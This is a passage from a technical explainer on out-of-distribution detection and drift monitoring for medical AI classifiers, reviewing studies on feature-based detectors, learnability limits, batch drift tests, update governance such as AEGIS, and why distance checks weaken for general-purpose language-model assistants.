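- **Combining distance with confidence** helped for some networks and datasets but gave no consistent improvement.
- **Outlier exposure**, which trains the classifier to be uncertain about a chosen set of foreign images, improved the detection of most new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes under changed conditions.
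- **Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own weights** became less useful as the training data grew. More data makes the weights more certain, but it doesn't make foreign inputs any rarer.
- **Using larger models** helped slowly. Even a very large version of DINOv2 lost more than 5% of AUROC on a hard test because its features did not fully separate familiar from foreign images.

The last result is less discouraging than Li and colleagues suggest, since a detector with an AUROC near 95% on a hard test would be very useful. But the largest model's actual detectors scored below this upper limit because they also gave weight to features that did not help.

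Li and colleagues conclude that detecting new classes from a classifier's features or confidence is often not a sensible goal. The radar study suggests that this conclusion is too strong for inputs that look nothing like the training data, though it is much more convincing for new classes that resemble the known ones. For each of the four networks, the detector flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise, without examples of either.

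### New classes that share the learned features

The network that could not distinguish dogs from familiar images was about 95% accurate on airplanes, cats and trucks, so high accuracy on known classes can't reveal this failure. Classifier confidence can't reveal it either, because the network calculates confidence from the same features.

A tumour classifier could fail in the same way. Suppose it separates two tumour types using methylation sites that reflect the cell each type grew from. A new type that grew from one of these cells may match the known type at those sites and differ only at sites the network ignores. Its embedding would then lie among that type's references.

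One possible solution is to give the classifier an extra class for "anything else" and train that class on foreign examples. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the foreign examples. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. By the same reasoning, a tumour classifier trained with carcinomas as foreign examples might catch other carcinomas but still miss a new type of brain tumour.

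The failure may become visible when the classifier gives several unflagged samples the same label and other evidence contradicts it. For example, the tumours might share a chromosomal change that is unusual for that class, or come from patients much younger than usual. A single such tumour may not stand out on a UMAP plot, because UMAP tends to pull isolated samples into existing clusters.

Testing the detector on withheld classes can show in advance where it is weak. A second distance, measured on raw methylation values or in a separate encoder, may detect differences that the classifier does not use, unless they occur at only a few sites.

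### Red ink and black ink on skin images

Anthony and colleagues found that small artefacts in images can become harder to detect as they become less like the training data, contrary to the usual assumption. To test this, they labelled the colour of the artefacts in 11,355 images and ran 40 detection methods, with 3,795 combinations of settings, on seven benchmarks from three public datasets of skin lesions, chest X-rays and industrial products.

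In the main experiment, networks learned to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions using 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts. The test images included ink marks or colour charts. The researchers counted an artefact's colour as similar to a lesion's if it was less than 90 units from the average lesion colour, with red, green and blue each measured from 0 to 255. Red charts were 81 units away and black ones 124.

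The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, although the paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative difference or one in percentage points. When the researchers compared red ink with green, purple and black ink together, all three distance scores had large gaps, but the top softmax probability had almost none:

| Score | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
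|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Local outlier factor | 82.4% | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 77.0% | 63.6% |
| Top softmax probability | 69.8% | 68.7% |

The paper's title refers to a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene. The missed ink marks matter because the classifier was about 9 percentage points less accurate on images with black ink and 20 points less accurate on those with purple ink.

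The comparison with red ink is uncertain, however, because only 22 images had red ink alone, which gives the Mahalanobis AUROC of 77.0% a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The published intervals are much narrower because they cover only the variation between 25 trained networks.

Ink colour could also be linked to something else. A clinic that uses red pens might, for example, have a different camera. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts in the skin images and kept their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave the other charts the average colour of a lesion. The AUROCs before and after were as follows:

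| Score | Red, orange or yellow charts | After turning them black | Other charts | After giving them the lesion colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 91.3% | 85.9% | 90.6% | 89.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 93.3% | 89.1% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.7% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Top softmax probability | 57.5% | 55.3% | 55.4% | 61.7% |

Turning the charts black made them harder to detect with all four scores, which supports colour as a cause. But for the three distance scores, the changes were much smaller than the gaps for ink. Giving the other charts the lesion colour made detection with kNN distance slightly worse, so the recolouring itself may affect detection.

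Anthony and colleagues report that the colour gap on the unaltered skin images averaged 7.1 percentage points for methods based on internal features and 1.5 points for methods based on confidence. For the recoloured charts, the gap between lesion-coloured and black charts averaged about 4 points for both kinds of method, so it is unclear whether colour affects distance scores more than confidence scores.

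The chest X-rays are stronger evidence that the effect depends on which features the classifier uses. The networks learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas. When the researchers added small squares to the test images, the Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares about 6% better than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, it detected dark squares about 4% better than bright ones.

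The industrial benchmarks provide less evidence. The metal-nut test has only eight images for each of two ink colours, and the two colours are almost equally far from the colour of the metal (41 and 45 units). The paper also treats blue as the similar colour in one place and black in another.

The results also depend on settings. For each type of artefact, the researchers reported the setting that worked best on the test images. A laboratory could not know that setting in advance. In some layers of the skin network, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black ink.

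### Removing the directions that hide the ink

Anthony and colleagues suggest that dissimilar colours move an embedding in directions where ordinary images vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so a large shift from black ink in one of these directions can add less to the score than a small shift from red ink in a direction where ordinary images vary little.

To test this, they found the principal directions of the training embeddings and measured how well each one separated similar from dissimilar artefact colours. Directions with more variance tended to separate the colours better, with a rank correlation of 0.47, which gives the explanation moderate support.

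Dividing by the variance can't explain the gap for kNN distance, because kNN distance doesn't divide by it. One possible reason is that the references are widely scattered in the same directions, so an embedding shifted by black ink may still land near some of them.

The researchers then removed the five directions that best separated the colours. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, an embedding h becomes

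h − UUᵀh.

They chose the directions using the colour charts and tested the result on the ink images. For the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for green, purple and black ink rose from 63.6% to 75.8%, while the AUROC for red ink stayed almost the same, at 77.5%. The gap between the two AUROCs shrank from 13.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

This remedy needs example artefacts with colour labels, and it is sensitive to the number of directions removed. Removing ten lowered the AUROC to 53.7% for red ink and 59.4% for the other colours. Five worked best, but the researchers found this on the same ink images they used for the test, so the improvement may be somewhat overstated. For XOOD-M, a score based on extreme values inside the network, removing the directions made detection worse for every colour.

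Anthony and colleagues also tried colour jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images. They consider it unreliable because the gap often remained and some confidence scores got worse. But for a laboratory that uses distance, light jitter may be the simpler remedy. It lowered classification accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points and raised detection scores for both groups of colours. With Mahalanobis distance, the scores rose to 85.6% for red ink and 70.9% for the other colours, and with kNN distance they rose to 90.1% and 77.3%.

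Staff may notice the problem when they find obvious marks on unflagged images, especially marks of one colour or brightness. A laboratory can test for it earlier by adding small patches of different colours to familiar images and comparing the scores. If images with one common artefact repeatedly go unflagged, a separate detector for that artefact may work better than adjusting the distance.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data alone

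Better features or another score could prevent some of these failures, but there are also mathematical limits on what any detector can guarantee. Fang, Li and colleagues studied these limits in a 2022 paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They considered a program that trains only on familiar examples and must later separate familiar inputs from foreign ones.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) summarises two of the results. First, no detector can be free of errors if familiar and foreign data overlap, meaning that the same input could come from either. Second, detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap. If the program chooses its rule from a family of limited flexibility, no fixed number of familiar examples guarantees a nearly optimal rule for every possible pair of familiar and foreign data.

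Garov and Chaudhuri prove that the problem remains even if the rules can be as flexible as necessary and the number of examples can depend on the data. This disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Any finite collection leaves gaps between its examples. A new sample in such a gap could be a rare form of a known tumour or the first case of an unknown one, and the collection is consistent with both.

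Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions:

| What is known about the data | Can a program learn to detect foreign inputs? |
|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign data do not overlap | Not in general |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the density of either the familiar or the foreign data changes smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and every point between two familiar points is also familiar | Not in general, if there are two or more features |
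| The same, and the familiar data also have a density, so that no single point or line holds a positive share of them | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every case |

In the second and third rows, a fixed number of examples is enough if the familiar data also lie within a region of known maximum size.

Suppose a gap separates foreign inputs from familiar ones, so that every foreign input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. An input within τ of a reference must then be familiar, so the detector can accept it. An input more than τ from every reference could be foreign, so the detector flags it. This is a nearest-neighbour detector (kNN with k = 1) with a threshold of τ. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false flags become rarer as the reference collection grows.

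However, the necessary collection can be enormous. If the familiar range of each feature is divided into ten intervals and the detector needs a reference for every combination of intervals, it needs 100 references for two features and 10 billion for ten. Real data usually occupy only a small part of this space, which is one reason detectors work with far fewer.

A tumour laboratory doesn't know τ, so it has to set its threshold from familiar samples, without this guarantee. New types that resemble known ones may leave no gap. The theorems prove that guaranteeing success requires some assumption about foreign data, not that a particular detector will fail. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) also notes that some conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is possible.

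If the distances of confirmed foreign samples fall within the range of a laboratory's calibration samples, the groups overlap, and moving the threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. A different measurement, such as a test for a specific mutation, may separate the two groups.

### Inputs chosen to pass the check

Testing a detector on inputs that are unfamiliar by accident, such as an unseen tumour type or a pen mark, doesn't show how it would perform against someone trying to get an out-of-distribution input past it. Anthony and colleagues, for instance, varied the colour of artefacts but did not search for the ones hardest to detect.

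A miss rate is an average over the inputs in a test, but an adversary needs only one success and can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. An adversary who learns from each result could do better. The detector is especially vulnerable to differences that the embedding ignores, because they don't increase the distance. The conformal guarantee limits only false flags on familiar inputs, so it doesn't protect against these attacks.

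Warning signs include many similar submissions from one source and an unusual number of scores just below the threshold. The operator can limit repeated submissions and avoid showing exact scores to outside users. A second check using a different kind of measurement also makes evasion harder, though not impossible. Before relying on the detector for security, the operator should ask independent testers to try to get foreign inputs past it.

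This risk is greater for a public website than for a hospital that collects its own tissue samples. A laboratory that has tested its detector only on inputs that were novel by accident should say so in the statement of intended use.

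## Keeping the detector valid after deployment

A laboratory validates its detector with the instruments and patients it has at the time. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) notes that protocols later change, patient populations shift and hospitals replace scanners. Rotalinti (2026) adds that even more accurate measurement technology can change the data a model receives. Such changes, gradual or sudden, are called drift. Drift can be too slight to push any one sample over the detector's threshold, so a laboratory should also test its samples in groups.

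### Testing a batch of inputs

A quality flag applies to a single input, while a batch test compares the scores of many recent inputs with those of the calibration set. An alarm from the batch test means that the inputs have changed as a group.

Suppose a laboratory replaces its array scanner, and the new one moves every sample slightly away from the references. None of the next 40 samples crosses the threshold for a 5% false-flag rate. That isn't unusual by itself, since about 13% of ordinary batches of 40 produce no flags. But 32 of the 40 samples score above the median of the 199 calibration samples. If the scanner made no difference, we would expect about 20. If we also treat the calibration median as exact, 32 or more would occur in only about one batch in 11,000.

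Sun and Lampert, in *KS(conf)*, proposed an early batch test that uses the classifier's confidence. The program stores the confidence values for a reference set of familiar inputs and compares them with the values for each new batch. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |F_batch(s) − F_ref(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of values at or below s. The program raises an alarm if D is too large.

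A laboratory can apply the same test to its OOD scores. In the scanner example, half the calibration scores but only 20% of the new ones lie at or below the calibration median, so D is at least 0.30. With 199 calibration samples and a batch of 40, D would exceed 0.28 only about 1% of the time if nothing had changed.

Sun and Lampert argue for testing batches mainly because a larger batch catches more changes without causing more false alarms. Suppose a change raises every score by half a standard deviation, and the scores are roughly normally distributed. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary samples then flags 13% of the shifted ones. A test on the average of 40 scores, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, detects the shift 94% of the time. But a single foreign sample barely changes that average, so the laboratory still needs to flag individual inputs.

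A batch test can also reveal that a familiar kind of input has stopped arriving. Sun and Lampert give the example of a supermarket whose customers suddenly buy only cheap products. Each product is still familiar, so a distance check flags none of them. But the distribution of confidence values may change if the classifier usually assigns higher confidence to some products than to others.

A test that runs every week needs a low false-alarm rate. A rate of 1% gives about one false alarm every two years, while a rate of 5% gives two or three a year. Several samples from one patient can raise the rate, because the test treats them as independent.

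### Checking whether a change has harmed the classifier

KS(conf) is meant to detect any change in the inputs, even changes that the classifier handles well. D3M, introduced in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), is meant to detect only changes that make the classifier less accurate. It generates alternative answers that the training data would also support and measures how often these differ from the classifier's own. It works in three stages.

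1. **Train.** The developers give the classifier a last layer that produces a range of plausible logits for each input instead of one fixed set. The classifier's answer comes from averaging the class probabilities over this range.
2. **Calibrate.** The program draws many batches of familiar inputs from a held-out set. For each batch it samples K alternative sets of answers, calculates how often each set differs from the classifier's answers, and records the highest rate.
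3. **Monitor.** The program calculates the same maximum for a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. It raises an alarm if the result is at or above a chosen percentile of the maximums recorded in calibration.

Suppose a batch has 20 inputs, and three alternative sets of answers differ from the classifier's on 2, 3 and 5 of them. The maximum disagreement is 5/20, or 25%. If 90% of the familiar batches had a maximum below 20%, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm for this batch.

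The monitor doesn't need the training data after launch, which helps when those data are patient records. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the training data and has to fine-tune models during use.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where a shift was known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm, with a target of at most 10% false alarms:

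| Test data | Batch size | D3M | Detectron | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 10 | 38% | 24% | 11% |
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 50 | 69% | 82% | 66% |
| Newly collected photographs of known classes | 10 | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Newly collected photographs of known classes | 50 | 74% | 83% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 10 | 89% | 97% | 16% |
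| Tissue slides from another hospital | 50 | 99% | 96% | 89% |

D3M did far better than the relative Mahalanobis distance on the photographs, where the shift was subtle but harmful. It was about as good as Detectron overall, but its results varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for heart disease records in batches of 50. According to Nguyen and colleagues' project page, the D3M averages include only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on familiar data.

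The most useful test for hospitals used GEMINI, a collection of Canadian hospital records. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to later half-year periods. The model's accuracy hardly fell, but several methods that measure differences between distributions, including the relative Mahalanobis distance, raised many alarms, while D3M raised few. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the new data. Accuracy fell clearly, and both D3M and the distance methods detected the change.

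D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, and its alternative classifiers share the original classifier's features. If a new tumour type has almost the same embedding as a known one, the alternatives may all assign it the same wrong class. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that changing only the last layer gives too little variety, so they add randomness when sampling answers. Too much randomness makes the monitor flag familiar batches too.

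Distance and disagreement therefore work best together. If distances rise but disagreement doesn't, the change may be harmless. The laboratory should confirm this by checking the classifier's answers on a random selection of the new samples.

### Updating the reference collection

When a change turns out to be harmless, the laboratory can add some of the new samples to its references so that the detector stops flagging them. An update has five steps.

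1. Review the flagged samples. A specialist decides whether each one is a familiar type, a type that the classifier doesn't cover or a bad measurement.
2. Measure the classifier's accuracy on familiar types from the new source. If it is poor, the detector should continue to flag them.
3. Label the accepted samples and add them to a new version of the collection, with bad measurements and uncovered types under their own labels.
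4. Recalibrate the threshold with recent familiar samples that are not in the collection.
5. Rerun the validation, including the tests with withheld classes and known faults.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a framework for controlling updates to medical AI, applies similar rules to training data. It keeps uncertain and out-of-distribution cases out of the dataset until reviewers have resolved them, and it records the source, collection dates, labelling method and reviewers for each batch.

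The calibration samples in step 4 should be selected at random from all familiar arrivals, flagged or not. Adding only the flagged ones, which reviewers have already labelled, raises the threshold too far. Suppose a laboratory has 199 calibration samples and adds 20 familiar ones that its detector wrongly flagged. All 20 score above the old threshold, which was the 190th smallest score, so the threshold rises to the 209th smallest of 219. The false-flag rate falls from 5% to about 1.8%, but the detector also misses more foreign samples.

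### When a program adds samples automatically

Automatic updates to the reference collection save work, but they can make a recurring fault look normal. Suppose a detector uses the distance to the fifth-nearest reference, and every incoming sample is added to the collection. If a broken scanner produces a series of nearly identical bad images, the detector flags the first five but passes the sixth, because the first five are now close neighbours in the collection.

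Adding only unflagged samples prevents this but not a fault that grows slowly. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the fault moves samples 0.8 units farther from the original references each week. With five or more samples a week, the distances are as follows:

| Week | Distance from the original references | Distance from the previous week's samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
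| 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

The detector never flags a sample, although by week 5 the samples are four times as far from the original references as the threshold allows. A laboratory can catch this by keeping an unchanged copy of its validated collection and scoring new samples against both that copy and the current collection. If the difference between the two scores grows, new samples may be drifting away from the original references.

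A simulation by Afdideh and colleagues shows that bad data can remain in a training set after a program detects a problem. The program added every batch to the training data for a sepsis model, whether or not it accepted the resulting model. For the last batch, the researchers corrupted 25,000 records by adding heavy noise and reversing 80% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones. The program rejected the resulting model, which detected only 43% of sepsis cases. But the corrupted records stayed in the training data and made up just over half of it.

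Automatic learning is also useful because the faults at one site tend to repeat. *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray scanner. Its detector is far more likely to receive badly taken X-rays than photographs of the ocean, and the typical errors depend on the scanner and its users. A detector that learns these errors could recognise them better than one that has learned only from good images.

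The same researchers, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, developed this idea in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2025. Their method starts with a detector trained only on familiar images. After each batch of unlabelled images, the current detector sorts all the images received so far into familiar and foreign, and the method trains a new detector on the result.

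Their method, CSO, begins with the score

s(x) = d_in(x) − λ · d_out(x),

where d_in is the average distance from image x to its two nearest familiar images, and d_out is the same for suspected foreign images. Both distances take the spread of the data into account, as the Mahalanobis distance does. The weight λ is zero at first and depends on how reliably the program can estimate the spread of each group. As suspected foreign images accumulate, CSO shifts towards an ordinary classifier trained to separate the two groups, and it relies on this classifier entirely after 300 of them.

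The table gives the AUROC averaged over the updates. The fixed detector uses the Mahalanobis distance and never learns from new images.

| Test | Fixed detector | Best other method | CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 85.3% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| X-rays of fingers, with other body parts as foreign | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| Photographs of the retina | 78.1% | 83.5% | 83.1% |

CSO helped most on chest X-rays, where 20% of the incoming images were foreign, compared with 10% in the other tests. In the finger test, which is closest to catching images sent to the wrong program, CSO beat the fixed detector by only one percentage point. The chest and retina tests treated images of healthy people as familiar and images of patients with disease as foreign, so they measure how well CSO finds disease, not how well it protects a classifier that has to diagnose it.

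CSO can also train on its own mistakes. If the detector accepts an out-of-distribution image, the program treats that image as familiar when training the next version. Sorting all images again at each step can correct some of these errors, but the tests did not include a fault that grew slowly. It would be safer for a specialist to confirm CSO's suggested labels before the images enter the reference collection.

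### Rules for medical AI that changes

Farhad Abtahi, an AEGIS researcher, told the Greek news site Newsbeast that most AI-based medical devices are "locked" after approval, meaning they don't learn during use, and that every improvement requires retraining and validation. A detector that updated itself after each batch would not fit this approach.

Afdideh and colleagues summarise how regulators handle planned changes. In August 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission for each one. If a detector is part of an approved device, its manufacturer would probably want the plan to cover new references and thresholds.

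In the European Union, Article 43(4) of the AI Act similarly exempts planned changes from a new conformity assessment if the manufacturer documented them in advance. The Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after release. According to Newsbeast, Article 72 of the AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to be monitored, subject to transition periods.

These rules concern changes to a device and its performance across many patients. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the rules don't specify how to detect drift, which thresholds to use or what to record. Reports of harm don't fill this gap. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI-based devices, which found that the FDA's database cannot capture drift because drift is not itself an adverse event.

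AEGIS is an attempt to turn these duties into a procedure. Newsbeast reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October 2026, following a preprint in March. After each retraining, the system assigns the new model to one of four categories:

- **Approve** if the model passes every check.
- **Conditional approval** if the data have drifted slightly or there are concerns about fairness or explainability, so that the model needs closer monitoring.
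- **Clinical review** if its performance is close to the safety limit or clearly below that of the first approved model.
- **Reject** if it falls below the safety limit.

A separate alarm warns that the model already in use may be unsafe. It can accompany any of the four decisions, because a new model may be ready while the old one is failing. Newsbeast stresses that AEGIS supports decisions but is not an approval authority.

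In the preprint's sepsis experiment, the drift score was the share of input features whose distribution had changed according to a KS test. The score stayed at 0 while all patients came from one hospital. It rose to 0.41 when half of a new batch came from another hospital, which led to conditional approval.

The experiment also showed that written rules need testing as much as the models they govern. A score from 0.30 to 0.70 counts as minor drift and a score above 0.90 as major, so a score of 0.80 triggers neither response. The system is also supposed to send a model for clinical review if its sensitivity falls more than 0.015 below the first approved model's 0.723. It sent one model with a sensitivity of 0.702 for review but approved the next, which had a sensitivity of 0.697.

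A second experiment, on outlining brain tumours in MRI scans, shows why a laboratory should keep a fixed test set. The researchers trained a model on scans taken after treatment, then gradually added scans taken before surgery. On new pre-surgery scans, the overlap between the model's outlines and experts' outlines rose from 0.836 to 0.931. On the fixed set of 200 post-treatment scans, the overlap rose to 0.742, then fell to 0.698 as the researchers added more pre-surgery scans, so AEGIS rejected the last five models. A laboratory should also keep a fixed test set for its reference collection, since a detector can improve on a new scanner's images while starting to miss faults it used to catch.

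Paragon Health Institute (2026), a US policy group that favours market-based reforms, has proposed a voluntary framework called Digital Similarity Analysis, which would compare an individual patient's data with a device's training and test data before a physician uses the device. If the patient is an outlier, the physician could choose not to use the device, seek further confirmation of its result or treat the result with less confidence.

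This is close to reference matching, with the manufacturer holding the references. Paragon argues that the arrangement would keep training data confidential and help hospitals that cannot afford outside consultants. It would also judge patients by their own data rather than by broad demographic groups. But physicians might not see the nearest cases, and patients from groups with few training examples could get more warnings. Paragon's announcement gives no similarity measure, threshold or error rate, so the arrangement remains a policy proposal rather than a tested method.

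### What to log and when to revalidate

A laboratory needs records to find out when a problem began and which patients it affected. For each sample, the log should contain:

- the OOD score, p-value and nearest references
- the classifier's answer and confidence
- the versions of the classifier, embedding, reference collection and threshold
- the hospital, instrument and preparation method
- the reviewer's finding and any change to the diagnosis

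The log should also include the result of every batch test, not just those that raised an alarm. AEGIS requires a record of the performance figures, thresholds, datasets, drift statistics and reasons behind each decision about an update. It identifies each dataset by a hash, a short code calculated from the dataset's contents, so that any later change can be detected.

Some events call for new tests straight away:

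| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new scanner, array model or preparation method | Measure some samples both ways, compare their scores, and check the classifier's accuracy on the new measurements. |
| A new hospital or patient group | Measure the false-flag rate and the classifier's accuracy on local samples before relying on the detector. |
| A retrained classifier or new embedding | Embed all references again, set a new threshold and repeat the full validation. |
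| New, removed or relabelled references | Recalibrate the threshold and rerun the fixed tests. |
| A batch alarm | Look for a cause, then check the classifier's answers on a random selection from the batch. |
| A foreign sample that the detector missed | Search the log for similar unflagged samples, correct any affected reports and add the case to the tests. |

*RAISE* (2023), a paper on the safety of AI in radiology, calls for a full clinical review and a repeat of the original quality-control study if the classifier's performance has fallen. It also suggests comparing the classifier's predictions with clinicians' diagnoses over time, which can reveal errors on samples that resemble the reference data.

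Regular checks are necessary even without an alarm. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* notes that hospitals with real, labelled drift events are hard to find, so there is little evidence of how often batch tests miss such events. A laboratory could, for example, review a random selection of unflagged samples every few months and repeat the fixed tests once a year.

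## Why the method weakens for general-purpose models

The Heidelberg classifier has one task, and its developers know every tumour profile they trained it on. Developers train a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, on text from much of the web, and people then use it to translate letters, write programs and ask about medicines. A user can still store references and measure an input's distance from them, but a large distance no longer means that the model never learned to handle the input.

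### Assumptions that fail

The method assumes that the training set is known, because the reference data is supposed to represent it. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) note in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* that training on broad web text has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so nobody outside the company can build a matching reference collection.

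Even with access to the training data, the method would need an enormous reference collection. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) samples 10,000 random documents from each of three training corpora, then matches sentences from other documents in the same corpus to the most similar document in the sample. The average cosine similarity was only 0.49 to 0.61, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Comparing single sentences with whole documents probably lowers these figures. But a sample of 10,000 contains only one in every 100,000 documents from a corpus of a billion, so most training texts will have no close match in it.

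The same uncertainty affects tests of a detector. A dataset chosen to supply foreign examples may already be in the model's training data, in which case those examples are not outside the training distribution. Anthony and colleagues left models such as CLIP out of their study of 40 detection methods because the training data probably included the public test images or similar ones.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test on scanned documents that mistakenly treated memos as foreign, although the model had trained on memos and the detector's references included them. The AUROC was 0.634 for kNN distance, 0.555 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.326 for a third score, which usually ranked the memos as more familiar than the real in-distribution documents. The cause could be found because the training data were known. With a commercial language model whose training data are undisclosed,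 the same result could look like a weak detector.

Testing a model for memorised questions gives only partial reassurance. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests whether language models can reconstruct questions from medical benchmarks, and uses another language model to judge the attempts. Reconstructions judged correct contained on average only 18.5% of the original words, compared with 10.9% for those judged incorrect. A model can therefore reproduce a question's content without its wording, and failing to reconstruct a question doesn't prove that it was absent from the model's training data.

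A sarcoma is foreign to a brain tumour classifier because it fits none of the classes. A language model has no fixed list of classes, since it writes text and one question can have many good answers. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that many detectors can't be used on language models because they need a classifier's output. Distance scores need only an embedding, so they can still be computed, but "a new class" no longer has a clear meaning.

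Every input to the tumour classifier is an array profile with the same set of measurements, but a prompt to a general-purpose model can be a single word, a contract or a program with an error message. A prompt's meaning can also depend on earlier messages. "What about for my daughter?" means something different after a question about cough syrup than after one about school holidays, but embedding the sentence alone gives the same result in both cases.

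An input's distance from the reference data is an imperfect guide to errors even in a narrow classifier. The link is weaker in a general-purpose model because the model can often answer questions that resemble nothing in a particular reference collection.

### A pharmacy assistant with 5,000 approved questions

Suppose a pharmacy builds an assistant on a large language model. Its pharmacists write 5,000 questions that the assistant may answer, and the program stores their embeddings as references. For each new question, it measures the distance to the nearest approved one. All four combinations of distance and correctness can occur:

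| | Answered rightly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Near** | "Should I take ibuprofen with food?" is almost identical to an approved question, and the answer is correct. | "Can I take ibuprofen late in pregnancy?" is close to an approved question about ibuprofen and breastfeeding. The assistant answers yes, although doctors advise against it. |
| **Far** | "What is the capital of Australia?" resembles no approved question, but the assistant correctly answers Canberra. | "How much of my sedative can I give my iguana?" resembles no approved question, and the assistant invents a dose. |

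A distance check flags both questions in the bottom row and neither in the top row, so it blocks the correct answer about Australia and allows the dangerous answer about pregnancy.

A stricter threshold might not help, because the pregnancy question could be closer to an approved question than many harmless rewordings are. Sentence embeddings depend strongly on topic and vocabulary, and sometimes change little when the meaning is reversed. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compares reference answers with their negations using one widely available embedding model and reports that they remained very similar. Only the language model's own conclusion was closer to the reference answer.

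Adding the pregnancy question to the approved list would reduce its distance to zero without changing the assistant's answer. The list records which questions the pharmacists want answered, and they would have to test separately whether the model answers them correctly.

A language model is also much more likely than a tumour classifier to be correct on inputs far from the reference data, because its training data may include a great deal about subjects that the pharmacists never considered.

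In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) measured this on a similar system, built around stored questions and answers about COVID-19 vaccines. For each query, the program retrieved the three most relevant stored questions and GPT-4o wrote an answer. The researchers used 150 queries that the stored material covered and 150 that they treated as out of scope, taken from an attack on a real vaccine chatbot by users of the message board 4chan. Two people rated each answer from 1 to 5.

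| Topic | Rating | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | Relevance | 4.71 | 4.37 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Correctness | 4.43 | 4.38 |
| Substance use | Relevance | 3.03 | 2.31 |
| Substance use | Correctness | 4.33 | 4.09 |

Answers to out-of-scope queries were clearly less relevant on both topics. Correctness did not differ statistically significantly, although the test on substance use had only 75 queries of each kind and could have missed a modest drop. Out-of-scope queries mostly led to answers that were true but didn't address what the user wanted. A flag based on distance would therefore have warned reasonably well of irrelevant answers but poorly of false ones.

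### How a long text hides a foreign sentence

Programs often turn a long text into one embedding by averaging the embeddings of its parts. Suppose a customer pastes in 100 sentences. Ninety-nine have embeddings exactly at the centre of the references, and one, which asks the assistant to write a loan application, lies at a distance of 10. The average lies at a distance of

(99 × 0 + 1 × 10) / 100 = 0.1.

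With a threshold of 1, the program would flag the loan request if it arrived alone, but the whole text is far below it. The text would need more than ten such sentences, all displaced in the same direction, to be flagged. Sentences displaced in opposite directions would cancel out.

Scoring every sentence separately solves this problem but creates many more chances for a false flag. If the threshold wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sentences, and these errors are independent, a text of 100 ordinary sentences has a 99.4% chance of at least one flag. To keep the rate at 5% for the whole text, the program could flag only about 0.05% of ordinary sentences, and setting such a threshold takes nearly 2,000 calibration sentences. It is simpler to calibrate the threshold on the highest sentence score from each of several hundred ordinary texts of similar length. Scoring sentences separately still misses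 a text that combines familiar sentences in an unfamiliar way.

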